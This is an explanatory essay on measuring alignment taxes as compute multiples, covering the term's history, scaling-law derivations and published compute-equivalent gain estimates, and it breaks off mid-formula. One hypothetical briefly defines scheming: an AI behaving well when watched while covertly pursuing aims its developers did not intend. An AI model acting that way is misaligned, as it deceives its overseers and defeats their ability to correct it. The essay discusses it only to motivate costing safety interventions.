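# Expressing Alignment Taxes as Effective-Compute Equivalents

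## What an alignment tax is and why it is stated in compute

An alignment tax is the extra money and time that an aligned AI system requires, plus any capability it loses, compared with an unaligned system of the same kind. "Aligned" roughly means that the system does what the people responsible for it intend; *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) used the working definition "helpful, honest, and harmless". The lost capability might be in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Effective-compute equivalents express that loss as an amount of training compute. For example, a model might perform as if its developer had trained it with a fifth less compute.

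In such comparisons, the intervention is the change a developer makes for safety or alignment, such as filtering dangerous documents out of the training data or fine-tuning a model for honesty. The baseline is the same model without that change.

### Training, compute and scaling curves

A large language model is a network with adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the developer adjusts the parameters so that the network gets better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic pretrained seven models, ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on 400 billion tokens. Most of the data came from web pages and books, and about a tenth was Python code.

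A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer fine-tunes it on examples of good answers and then commonly applies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the model for the kind of response people prefer. Many alignment interventions are part of post-training, but some, such as data filtering, change pretraining.

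Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP for Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model. Inference compute is the number of operations a trained model uses each time it answers. A similar rule puts it at about two operations per parameter per token, or roughly 10¹¹ per token for a model of that size. The developer pays for training once, but inference costs recur with every use and can rise if a user lets the model reason for longer or make several attempts.

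Developers judge a trained model by its loss and its benchmark scores. Loss is the model's average error in predicting the next token of text it was not trained on, so lower is better. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as exam questions or programming problems, and the score is usually the percentage the model gets right. Plotting either measure against training compute, for models trained with the same recipe, gives a scaling curve. Loss typically falls smoothly with diminishing returns, towards a floor that more compute cannot lower, because text is partly unpredictable. Benchmark scores rise less regularly and stop at 100%. A researcher can use a scaling curve to find the compute that corresponds to a given level of performance, and every compute equivalent depends on this step.

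### The history of the term

Extra development time was the first part of the alignment tax to draw attention. In February 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, published a page which the EA Forum's entry *Alignment tax* lists as *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). Yudkowsky compared a project that hurries where it can but stays careful with one that cuts every corner, assuming that both had the same ideas and similar computing resources. On this view, the careful project would take at least 50% or two years longer, whichever was less. Much of the argument relied on analogies with engineering, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch.

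Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used the phrase "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk, the earliest use in Wiktionary's entry for the term, and credited the idea to Yudkowsky. He said there may be some tension between an AI that robustly tries to do what its user wants and an AI that is as competent as possible. He called the gap between them the tax, "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". According to the EA Forum's entry, he distinguished two ways of dealing with it. One is to get developers to accept the tax, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them to coordinate. The other is to lower it, by making existing algorithms easier to align or by advancing those that are already easier to align.

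Askell and colleagues then measured a tax directly. They used a very light intervention, a 4,600-word prompt placed before the test problems. It consisted of fourteen invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. On two tests of Python programming, the prompt made small models significantly worse and the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of word prediction, it slightly lowered the scores of models of every size, though changes in the formatting of the questions moved the scores much more. The researchers concluded that prompting of this kind imposes little tax on large models, but that heavier interventions might still impose one. These results are informative but hard to combine into a single figure, because the prompt lowered some scores and raised others, and its effect on Lambada was smaller than the effect of formatting.

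A few months later, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) discussed the alignment tax in describing InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of GPT-3 fine-tuned with human feedback. It explained why the size of the tax matters in practice: "Any technique with a high tax might not see adoption." Ouyang and colleagues judged the cost of making their models more aligned to be modest compared with the cost of pretraining, and considered RLHF a low-tax technique.

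### Three taxes, and which of them needs a unit

"Cost" in these discussions refers to several things. Jan Leike, who had worked on InstructGPT at OpenAI, separated them in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

A performance tax exists when the aligned model does worse at some capability than the unaligned baseline. The tax is defined separately for each capability, so one model can have a tax on translation and none on coding. The tax can also be negative. Leike reports that most of OpenAI's customers preferred InstructGPT to base models of similar size, and that in human evaluations even a version with 1.3 billion parameters beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 when GPT-3 was given a few worked examples in its prompt.

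A development tax is the effort and expense of alignment work, including researchers' time, compute, and payment for human feedback. Leike's rough guess for InstructGPT was 5–20% of GPT-3's development cost. Most of that expense did not depend on model size, so the same work would have been a much smaller share of the cost of developing a model ten times larger.

A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time it takes to turn a pretrained model into a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3, the tax was about nine months. By the time Leike was writing, OpenAI could reuse enough data and code to align a model in three months, but Leike expected the existing methods to stop working once models could do tasks that people struggle to evaluate.

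Compute equivalents mainly measure the performance tax. Development costs are already stated in dollars and delays in months, but a drop in performance is stated in whatever units the test uses. Leike proposed measuring the drop by how much more inference compute the aligned model needs to make up the loss, since compute converts readily into money.

Stating a tax in terms of money helps a developer judge whether it is tolerable, which depends on the circumstances. In a market where several companies sell similar models and customers switch easily, Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. Much larger taxes are tolerable for AI systems that do alignment research and face no market competition. If such research would cost 1% of the budget for developing a new AI system, a 1,000% tax would raise that to only 11%. Under some assumptions, Leike would accept a tenfold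 or even hundredfold tax. These thresholds are all ratios of cost, so a developer who knows only that an intervention lowered a benchmark score by two points cannot tell whether its tax is tolerable.

### Why "two points lower" is hard to act on

Suppose a developer is considering a training method that might make scheming less likely, where scheming means that an AI system behaves well when it expects scrutiny but covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The method lowers the model's score on a science benchmark from 70% to 68%. The developer now knows that the method hurts performance, but very little about how much.

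Benchmark scores are hard to interpret partly because most benchmarks are collections of tasks that somebody chose, so the same difference in score can represent different amounts of ability at different points on the scale. Vaintrob's *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* illustrates this with FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more problems solved, which might reflect a broad advance in mathematical skill or a single trick that works on 60 similar problems. A fall in the score is ambiguous in the same way.

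Gregory Lewis (2026) generalizes this argument in *General capability - and capabilities generally - have no good y-axis*. Inferring a capability from a score takes two steps, from the score to whatever the test measures and from there to the capability itself. Even if the relationship at either step is imprecise, scores can still be used to rank people. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better. Lewis argues that other measures have the same problem. Loss is like reaction time in people, which correlates with intelligence but isn't proportional to it, and the spacing of the scale in an index that combines many benchmarks comes from the assumptions of its statistical model.

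Lewis calls this "a counsel of despair", and it is hard to answer as an account of what scores mean. A compute equivalent avoids part of the problem, because a researcher needs to know only when two scores are equal to find the amount of compute at which the baseline does as well as the altered model. Any rescaling of the benchmark that preserves the order of scores keeps equal scores equal, so the answer in compute stays the same. Compute also has a true zero and meaningful ratios, which scores lack, so 2 × 10²⁴ operations are twice as many as 10²⁴. A compute equivalent still does not fix a benchmark that measures the wrong thing, since a multiple derived from a multiple-choice test measures the tax only on the skills that the test exercises.

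Suppose the developer's two points are worth a factor of 1.2 in training compute, on a run that costs $100 million and occupies a cluster for 90 days. As a first approximation, the intervention then costs as much as another $20 million of computing, which is 18 more days on the same machines. The developer can weigh that against what else the money would buy and how much it values a lower risk of scheming.

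AI companies also have reason to want the tax stated in compute because researchers already measure training improvements that way. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the field constantly produces ideas that make things "more effective or efficient" (quoted in Willison, *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, 2025). Epoch AI similarly writes, in its account of its capabilities index, that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. Researchers express the value of a single improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to improve performance by the same amount. An intervention that reduces effective compute by a factor of 1.2 cancels an improvement with a compute-equivalent gain of 1.2.

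### Score at fixed spending, spending at fixed score

Choosing a unit means choosing between two ways of comparing models. Tom Cunningham describes both for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, in *Metrics of Agent Ability* (July 2026), a note from METR, a research organisation that evaluates such systems. He represents each agent by a function *s*(*x*), its score when someone spends *x* on the task, where *x* may be money, tokens or time. "Score at Fixed Expenditure" compares agents' scores at the same *x*. "Expenditure at Fixed Score" compares the smallest *x* each agent needs to reach a target score.

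Cunningham's curves concern spending while an agent works, but the same distinction applies if *x* stands for training compute. "Two points lower than a baseline with the same training compute" compares scores at a fixed amount of compute, while a compute multiple is the ratio between the amounts of compute needed to reach the same score.

The same loss can look very different in benchmark points and in compute. Suppose that the baseline gains four points on a benchmark with every doubling of training compute, and that an intervention lowers the score by two points. The baseline could have reached that lower score with half a doubling less, or about 71% of the compute, so the developer has used roughly 1.4 times the compute that score required. If a doubling adds only one point on another benchmark, the same two-point loss equals two doublings, a factor of four.

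A score at a fixed budget is adequate where the curve has levelled off, since any reasonable budget then gives nearly the same result. Where scores are still climbing, the result depends on the budget the tester chose. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives an example from software and hacking tasks. Tasks that take people longer also require more tokens from an agent, so a capped budget cuts off the longest ones first and can understate what the model can do.

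Measuring spending at a fixed score also has weaknesses. It gives a finite number only if the model can reach that score. A single multiple describes the whole difference between two models only if their spending differs by the same factor at every score. Cunningham doubts that this holds across successive generations of models, because newer ones seem to reach scores that an earlier model could hardly have reached at any level of spending. An intervention may also change the shape of a scaling curve as well as shift it. The multiple at a score of 50% then differs from the multiple at 80%, so anyone who quotes a multiple has to state the score it applies to.

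## How a capability loss is converted into a compute multiple

Converting a capability loss into a compute multiple means finding where the altered model's performance falls on the baseline's scaling curve. The arithmetic is simple, but the result depends heavily on the curve.

### Where "effective compute" comes from

Researchers first used this method to measure progress in algorithms. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) compared the compute used to train AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, with the compute needed to match its performance in 2019. The paper set the target at 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a photograph-labelling test that allows five guesses per picture, and counted the operations each later design needed to reach it. The most efficient design needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet.

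The same paper proposed a notion of effective compute. The largest training runs of 2018 used about 300,000 times as much compute as those of 2012, and algorithms had become about 25 times more efficient over those years by the AlexNet measure. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two to get a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute, an estimate they called more speculative than the rest of the work. This is how much more compute researchers would have needed to bring 2012 models up to 2018 capabilities by scaling alone. They allowed for more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Effective compute is therefore always relative to a reference recipe, in this case that of 2012.

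Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, carried the idea over to text. They started from a formula known as the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss, the floor of the scaling curve. The other two terms are the errors that come from having a finite model and finite data. Ho and colleagues then replaced *N* and *D* with an "effective model size" and "effective data", which grow with the year of publication *Y*, counted from a reference year *Y*₀:

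*N*eff = *N* · exp(*α*′(*Y* − *Y*₀)) and *D*eff = *D* · exp(*β*′(*Y* − *Y*₀))

A newer model behaves as if it had more parameters (*N*eff) and training data (*D*eff) than its actual *N* and *D*. Since training compute is roughly 6*ND*, effective compute is roughly 6 × *N*eff × *D*eff. "Algorithmic Progress in Language Models" used evaluations of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months.

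An alignment intervention can act like this progress in reverse. Suppose a filter makes each remaining token 20% less useful for training. Effective data falls by 20%, and so does effective compute, provided the developer rebalances model size and data accordingly. The developer has then used 1.25 times the compute that the same result would have required without the filter.

### Deriving the two multiples

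For a given budget, the developer has to choose between a larger model and more data. If the developer always splits compute between them in the best proportion, loss depends on compute alone. The forum post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* rewrites the Chinchilla law in this way, and its two error terms then fall at almost the same rate, with exponents of 0.156 and 0.151. One term is a good enough stand-in for both:

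*L*(*C*) = *E* + *aC*^(−*g*)

*C* is training compute, *a* sets how high the curve starts, and *g*, here about 0.15, sets how fast it falls. The floor, *E*, is 1.69 in the Chinchilla law, and the second term is the reducible loss. Weng (2026) notes in *Scaling Laws, Carefully* that a power law of this kind is a straight line on log-log axes. Because this formula includes a floor, only the reducible loss forms a straight line.

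Now let *L*₁(*C*) be the loss of a model trained with the intervention on the same total compute, including any compute that the intervention itself uses. The compute slowdown, *s*, is the compute actually spent divided by the compute at which the baseline does equally well, so it satisfies

*L*(*C*/*s*) = *L*₁(*C*)

Putting *C*/*s* into the baseline formula gives *E* + *aC*^(−*g*) · *s*^*g* = *L*₁(*C*). Subtracting *E* from both sides and dividing by the baseline's reducible loss leaves

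*s*^*g* = *q*, where *q* = (*L*₁(*C*) − *E*) / (*L*(*C*) − *E*)

and therefore *s* = *q*^(1/*g*). The ratio *q* compares the reducible losses of the altered model and the baseline at the same compute. If *q* is 1.05, the intervention has raised reducible loss by 5%.

The recovery multiple, *r*, is the factor by which compute must grow, with the intervention kept, to regain the baseline's original performance:

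*L*₁(*rC*) = *L*(*C*)

Solving this also requires a curve for the altered recipe. If that curve is *L*₁(*C*) = *E* + *bC*^(−*h*), with the same floor but its own constant and exponent, the same steps give *r*^*h* = *q*, or *r* = *q*^(1/*h*). Both multiples come from the same ratio *q*. The slowdown uses the baseline's exponent because it measures how much less compute the baseline recipe would need to match the altered model. To recover the lost capability, the developer would have to add compute to the altered recipe, so the recovery multiple uses that recipe's exponent.

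The slowdown and the recovery multiple are equal when *h* = *g*. In that case *q* is *b*/*a* at every budget, and *L*₁(*C*) = *L*(*C*/*s*) with a constant *s*, so the intervention shifts the whole curve sideways by a constant distance on a logarithmic compute axis. If the exponents differ, so do the multiples, except where the curves cross. For curves of any shape, the slowdown is the horizontal gap between the curves at the altered model's loss, and the recovery multiple is the gap at the baseline's loss. The two agree at every budget only if the gap is constant.

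On the $100 million run with a slowdown of 1.2, the altered model performs like a baseline that cost $83 million. Spending another $20 million is certain to recover the lost performance only if the slowdown stays constant as compute increases.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) note the same ambiguity in the compute-equivalent gain in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They measure the extra compute that would match an enhancement, but point out that one could equally well measure the compute the enhancement saves at unchanged performance, and that the two answers differ unless the gain is the same at every scale. An alignment tax is a compute-equivalent gain below 1. A gain of 0.8, for example, is a slowdown by a factor of 1/0.8, or 1.25.

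### Small differences in loss, large differences in compute

With *g* = 0.15, the exponent 1/*g* is about 6.7, so the conversion magnifies small differences in loss. A 1% increase in reducible loss gives a slowdown of 1.07, a 5% increase gives 1.38, and a 10% increase gives 1.89. For very small increases, each 1% is equivalent to needing about 7% more compute. A 10% increase is equivalent to wasting nearly half the compute in the training run.

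These percentages refer to reducible loss, which researchers calculate by subtracting an estimate of *E* from the measured total loss. Suppose the baseline has a loss of 2.00 and the altered model 2.02. If *E* is 1.70, the baseline's reducible loss is 0.30, the gap of 0.02 raises it by 6.7%, and the slowdown is about 1.5. If *E* is 1.85, the baseline's reducible loss is 0.15, the same gap raises it by 13%, and the slowdown is about 2.3.

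*E* is hard to estimate independently. The blog post *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* explains that the floor includes at least the average entropy of the next token, which is how unpredictable the text is even to a perfect predictor. It adds that early fits assumed a floor of zero, which biased their exponents. Ho and colleagues tried to estimate *E* from their collection of published models, but the estimate was so poor that they left it out of most of their fits. This made little difference to their estimated doubling times.

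The damage can be limited because *E* and *g* are not independent in a fit. A higher floor leaves less reducible loss, which then has to fall faster to match the same data. In the example above, a curve with *E* = 1.85 and *g* = 0.30 has the same slope at that budget as a curve with *E* = 1.70 and *g* = 0.15, and the two give slowdowns of 1.52 and 1.54. For a small gap, the slowdown depends mainly on the local slope of the curve, which a researcher can measure by training a second baseline at a nearby budget. With either pair of values, a baseline given half the compute would have a loss of about 2.03. The altered model's loss of 2.02 falls between those of the two baselines, so its slowdown is between 1 and 2 whatever the floor is.

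The main risk is combining an exponent from one study with a floor from another. The explainer *scaling laws* compares the Chinchilla law with an earlier fit from 2020, which had no floor and a compute exponent of about 0.050. Applying that exponent to a reducible loss of 0.30 would turn the gap of 0.02 into a slowdown of 3.6.

### When the curves are not parallel

Much of the writing on effective compute assumes that the scaling curve shifts sideways by a constant factor. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, for instance, describes a year of algorithmic progress as lowering the constant in front of the scaling law by a factor of three without changing how quality scales with resources. If alignment interventions worked like that, a single compute multiple would describe a tax at every compute budget.

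Suppose instead that an intervention lowers the exponent from 0.15 to 0.14 and does nothing else. The baseline and the altered recipe start with equal loss at some small budget, and the developer then raises compute by a factor *k*. The ratio of reducible losses becomes *k*^0.01, which gives

*s* = *k*^(0.01/0.15) and *r* = *k*^(0.01/0.14)

After a thousandfold rise in compute, reducible loss is 7% higher than the baseline's, which corresponds to a slowdown of about 1.58 and a recovery multiple of 1.64. After a millionfold rise, the slowdown is 2.5 and the recovery multiple is 2.7. An intervention that appeared to waste no compute in a small experiment wastes more than half of it at this scale, although the exponent has changed by only 0.01.

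The two multiples differ only modestly here. For a $100 million run at the thousandfold point, the cost of regaining the baseline's performance would be $158 million if estimated from the slowdown, while the true cost would be $164 million. Their growth with scale matters far more. However, if an intervention raises the floor *E*, the slowdown can be finite even though no amount of extra compute recovers the loss.

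Published scores do not show whether the exponents are fixed or change over time. Ho and colleagues' model predicted held-out results about as well with changing exponents as with fixed ones. Controlled experiments can distinguish the two. A newsletter post from Epoch AI cites one in which the advantage of the transformer, the standard design for language models, over an older design grew from 6.3-fold to 26-fold as compute rose thirtyfold.

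### Benchmarks with a floor and a ceiling

Benchmark scores need a different curve, because they start at the level of guessing and stop at a maximum. A common choice is an S-shape in the logarithm of compute. Let *S* be the score, *f* the floor, *u* the ceiling and *C*ₘ the compute at which the score is halfway between them. Then

(*S* − *f*) / (*u* − *S*) = (*C*/*C*ₘ)^*k*

The left-hand side is the distance climbed divided by the distance still to go. It rises as a power of compute with exponent *k*, so the conversion again takes the ratio of the baseline's value to the altered model's and raises it to the power 1/*k*. The recovery multiple again uses the altered recipe's own *k*, and it equals the slowdown if the intervention only shifts the curve sideways.

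On a multiple-choice test with four options, *f* is 25% and *u* is 100%. If *k* is 0.5, quadrupling compute doubles the ratio, and a two-point loss converts as follows.

| Baseline score | Score with the intervention | Compute slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 28% | 26% | 9.5 |
| 62.5% | 60.5% | 1.24 |
| 90% | 88% | 1.5 |
| 99% | 97% | 9.5 |
| 26% | 24% | none exists |

In the middle of the range, the curve is steep, and a two-point difference in score corresponds to about a quarter more compute. Near either end, the curve is almost flat, so a small difference in score corresponds to a very large difference in compute, which also makes the result fragile. For example, if the altered model in the first row had scored 27% instead of 26%, the slowdown would have been 2.3. In the last row, the altered model does worse than guessing, and no point on the baseline curve matches it.

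The ceiling causes the same problem as *E* does for loss. If 2% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong, its real ceiling may be nearer 98% than 100%. A fall from 96% to 94% corresponds to a slowdown of 4.2 if the ceiling is 98%, but 2.4 if it is 100%.

Fitting a straight line instead of an S-curve does not help. Davidson and colleagues did this for Minerva, a Google model fine-tuned on scientific and mathematical text. On MATH, a hard set of mathematics problems, the line implied that fine-tuning combined with majority voting, where the model writes many solutions and submits the most common answer, was worth 1,200,000 times more training compute. On the easier GSM8k, the multiple for the same combination was 6. They regarded some of these figures as implausible and blamed the straight-line fit. When the line is shallow, a large gain in score translates into a very large compute multiple.

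The method fails when the baseline does not improve with compute. On one set of algebra questions in the same paper, a baseline with 175 billion parameters scored below one with 52 billion. The formula still returned 0.05, which Davidson and colleagues called meaningless. Hernandez and Brown suggest studying the plot of the whole scaling curve when a comparison yields an astronomical factor.

### What the baseline curve has to satisfy

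All of these formulas assume the baseline curve is already known. To convert an intervention's capability loss into a compute multiple, a researcher needs a baseline curve for the same recipe, tuned equally well, over the right range of compute and on the same test.

"The same recipe" means that the intervention is the only difference between the altered model and its baseline. Davidson and colleagues could not always achieve this with published results. One of their comparisons set Orca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, against ChatGPT, which has a different architecture and different training data, so the multiple combines the effect of fine-tuning with the effects of all the other differences between the two models. The recipe should also divide compute well between model size and data. Ho and colleagues calculate that adopting the Chinchilla division reduces the compute needed to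 reach a given loss by a factor of two to four, depending on scale. If the altered model used the Chinchilla division and its baseline used the older one, that reduction could hide a substantial tax.

The slope of performance against compute is also distorted if the baseline models divide their compute badly between size and training data. Google's largest PaLM model had too little training data for its size, so it gained less from its extra compute than a better-balanced model would have. This makes the slope too shallow, which inflates the compute multiples for both taxes and gains. Using the PaLM models as a baseline, Davidson and colleagues estimated that asking a model to reason step by step was worth a compute multiple of more than 9 on many benchmarks. With Anthropic models that they expected to be better balanced, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests, though they thought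 the choice of less mathematical tasks explained part of the drop.

Tuning matters nearly as much. Hernandez and Brown smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which governs how large a step the network takes at each update, for every model except AlexNet. This often raised the efficiency they measured by a factor of two to four, with no meaningful difference in final accuracy. A developer who spends weeks tuning the altered recipe but runs the baseline on default settings could easily miss a slowdown of 1.4, and one who tunes only the baseline could measure a slowdown that doesn't exist. The stopping point also affects the result. AlexNet reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the data and gained only another 0.3 points in the rest. If its training had stopped at 62 passes, Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 would have been 30.

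In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) survey work on scaling laws and conclude that the choice of equation, training setup or optimization method can change the fitted law and with it a study's conclusions. A researcher should therefore make the same choices when fitting the baseline and the altered recipe.

The two multiples require the curve to cover different ranges of compute. If the intervention lowers performance, measuring the slowdown requires baseline runs at or below the budget in question, which cost less than the run under assessment. Measuring the recovery multiple requires runs with the intervention above that budget, which a developer working at the limit of its resources cannot carry out. In practice, researchers can often measure a slowdown, but at the largest scales they have to extrapolate a recovery multiple. Epoch AI's newsletter gives an example of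 a long extrapolation, from transformer experiments that stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP to efficiency at 10²³ FLOP.

Finally, both models must take the same test. If the test measures loss, both need the same held-out text, tokenized in the same way, because changing the tokenization alone can improve the measured loss. A filter that removes chemistry papers from one model's training data must not also remove them from only that model's test text. The test must also be sensitive to the intervention's effects. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so a curve of pretraining loss cannot measure the capability lost to an intervention made at that stage. The researcher instead needs a benchmark curve, with scores that stay clear of the benchmark's floor and ceiling.

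## Estimates from published results: compute-equivalent gains

A researcher who cannot afford to train the models for a baseline curve can try to assemble one from published scores. Davidson and colleagues did this in December 2023 for fourteen techniques that improve a language model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a calculator. They ran no experiments of their own. The techniques date from 2020 to 2023 and many of the models are GPT-3 or its contemporaries, so the individual estimates are now out of date, but others have since applied the method to newer models and built forecasts on it. All of this work measures gains, and reversing the method to measure a loss, such as an alignment tax, raises additional problems.

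### Reading a gain off other people's scores

In each paper, Davidson and colleagues looked for a smaller model with the enhancement that outperformed a larger model without it. Dividing the larger model's training compute by the smaller one's gives a lower bound on the compute-equivalent gain, because the baseline still performed worse with that much extra compute. If the smaller model fell just short, they used the ratio as a rough estimate. Where a paper gave baseline scores at three or more scales, they could fit a curve to estimate how much compute the baseline would need to match the enhanced model.

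They sorted the enhancements into five classes. One example from each shows the range of gains and costs.

| Class | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining compute | Inference cost, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to use a web browser | over 13 on a question-answering test | about 0.01% | 1 |
| Prompting | A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks; about 2 on some other tests | none | 5–50 |
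| Scaffolding (programs that organise many calls to a model) | LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 |
| Solution choice | A "verifier" model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26 on a mathematics test | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Data | Fine-tuning on coding puzzles that models wrote and solved | over 22 on a coding test | about 0.04% | 1 |

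Toolformer, another case from the tools class, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters that was fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and one other tool. Training the original model took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, and training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³, roughly 20 times as much. Toolformer beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, so its gain on those tests is over 20. On question answering it beat a model with seven times its training compute. On translation it showed no significant improvement, even with the translator, so its gain there is 1. The fine-tuning used about 0.1% of the original training compute.

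The verifier in the table comes from a study of school-level mathematics problems. A 6-billion-parameter model generated 100 solutions to each problem, and a fine-tuned copy scored them to select the best. This outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model that had taken 26 times as much compute to train. Training the verifier took little compute, but each answer required generating and scoring 100 solutions.

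The earlier verifier learned only from whether the final answer was right. A later version learned from people's judgements of every step in a solution, which raised the score by about 8 points. Davidson and colleagues had no pair of models that would give the compute equivalent directly, so they estimated it from how the score rose with compute. With the older kind of verifier, a model pretrained with about 200 times more compute had scored 72%, against 52% for the smaller model. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, a gain of 8 points is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200^(8/20), or about 8. Fine-tuning used only 0.001% as much compute as pretraining. However, the compute figure leaves out the work of the people who labelled 800,000 reasoning steps, which at five seconds each is more than a thousand hours.

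Davidson and colleagues' main finding was that some enhancements offer gains equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute at less than 1% of the cost. That figure covers only the one-time cost of fine-tuning, not labour or the higher cost of each answer. There were exceptions, such as Minerva, whose fine-tuning on scientific papers took about 10% as much compute as pretraining.

### Biases in the published gains

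Several features of the method push the estimates up. When a benchmark offered more than one pair of models, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the pair with the highest gain. They also warned that people who invent a technique tend to test it where it works well, and to compare it with extra training compute when the comparison makes it look good.

Some gains are also inflated because the baseline improves little with scale. WebGPT, combined with a step that picks the best of several answers, had a gain of over 220 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. But according to a survey of results in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026), the largest ordinary pretrained models have been the least truthful. The 220 may therefore reflect only the size ratio of the two models available. Davidson and colleagues declined to give a number for tasks that no bare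 model can attempt, such as running code and acting on the result.

They had little confidence in single estimates but considered them informative in aggregate. Averaging reduces random errors, but choosing favourable tests and pairs biases most of the estimates upward. The gain for step-by-step reasoning, for example, shrank sharply when they switched from PaLM to Anthropic's models. However, many of the figures are lower bounds. The safest conclusion is that changes after training that take little compute can improve performance on the tasks they suit as much as several times more pretraining compute would.

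Davidson and colleagues recommended controlled experiments, and Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, ran some for changes to the training recipe. On small language models, a combination of techniques that they expected to help at every scale gave a compute-equivalent gain of up to 3.5. Techniques that they expected to help mainly at large scale lowered performance in the smallest models and caught up with the baseline as size increased. They also estimated some gains from published results. For the transformer, two pairs of models from the same 2017 paper gave gains of about 20 and about 50, so the choice of pair alone changed the estimate by a factor of more than two.

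### Reasoning models

The best-known recent use of the method is on reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. Almost a year later, Epoch AI asked how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1.

Epoch AI fitted an S-curve relating score to training compute for OpenAI's GPT models. It then found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score and divided that by GPT-4o's training compute. This ratio, the compute-equivalent gain, was about 9 for o1 at its highest reasoning setting on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Across GPQA Diamond and two mathematics tests, MATH level 5 and a mock version of the AIME competition, the gains for early reasoning models were on the order of 10. For the GPT models, the gain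 was larger on the mock AIME than on MATH.

Epoch AI made a second estimate from Anthropic's models, assuming that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. This time the gain was larger on MATH than on the mock AIME. With the longest thinking budget, the gain was still four times higher on the mock AIME than on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI could not make similar estimates for most other developers, because they had released too few suitable models or had not disclosed enough about their compute.

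Much of this gain comes from using more compute at inference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and extended thinking multiplied that by 10 to 20. Epoch AI attributed roughly equal shares of the gain to the training and to the longer thinking, so a total gain of 10 would be a factor of about 3 from each. Another error probably makes the estimate too low. The newer GPT models on the curve had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, so the curve is steeper than compute alone would make it, and o1's score corresponds to less extra compute.

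Reasoning brought essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, but it raised scores by more than five percentage points on most of the others. Scores rose little on tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI expected the returns to reasoning to stay high for at least another year, especially in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI's later analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, fits that expectation. It found that on three of four measures of capability, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times faster than other models. But developers changed several other things in the same months, so reasoning may not account for all of these gains.

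MIRI's policy paper *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* soon cited the figure of 10 in discussing rules that apply to models trained with more than a given amount of compute. If a model can gain that much after pretraining, its pretraining compute is a poor guide to what it can do.

### From single gains to a forecast

A forecaster needs to know the combined value of all the available enhancements. SaferAI, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI models, wanted to estimate how much more capable a leaked or openly released model would become as people kept adding enhancements to it. Lifland, Becker and Campos attempted this for SaferAI in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (March 2024), starting from the estimates of Davidson and colleagues.

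They first adjusted each gain to an imaginary "average task". For instance, WebGPT seemed to give a compute-equivalent gain of 20 on question answering. They treated that as relevant to two of the five kinds of task they cared about, so they multiplied 20 by 2/5 to get 8. Then they combined the gains within each class, using guesses about how much similar techniques overlap.

To combine the classes, they sorted the five totals from largest to smallest and raised each to a smaller power than the one before:

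total gain = *C*₀ × *C*₁^*M* × *C*₂^(*M*²) × *C*₃^(*M*³) × *C*₄^(*M*⁴)

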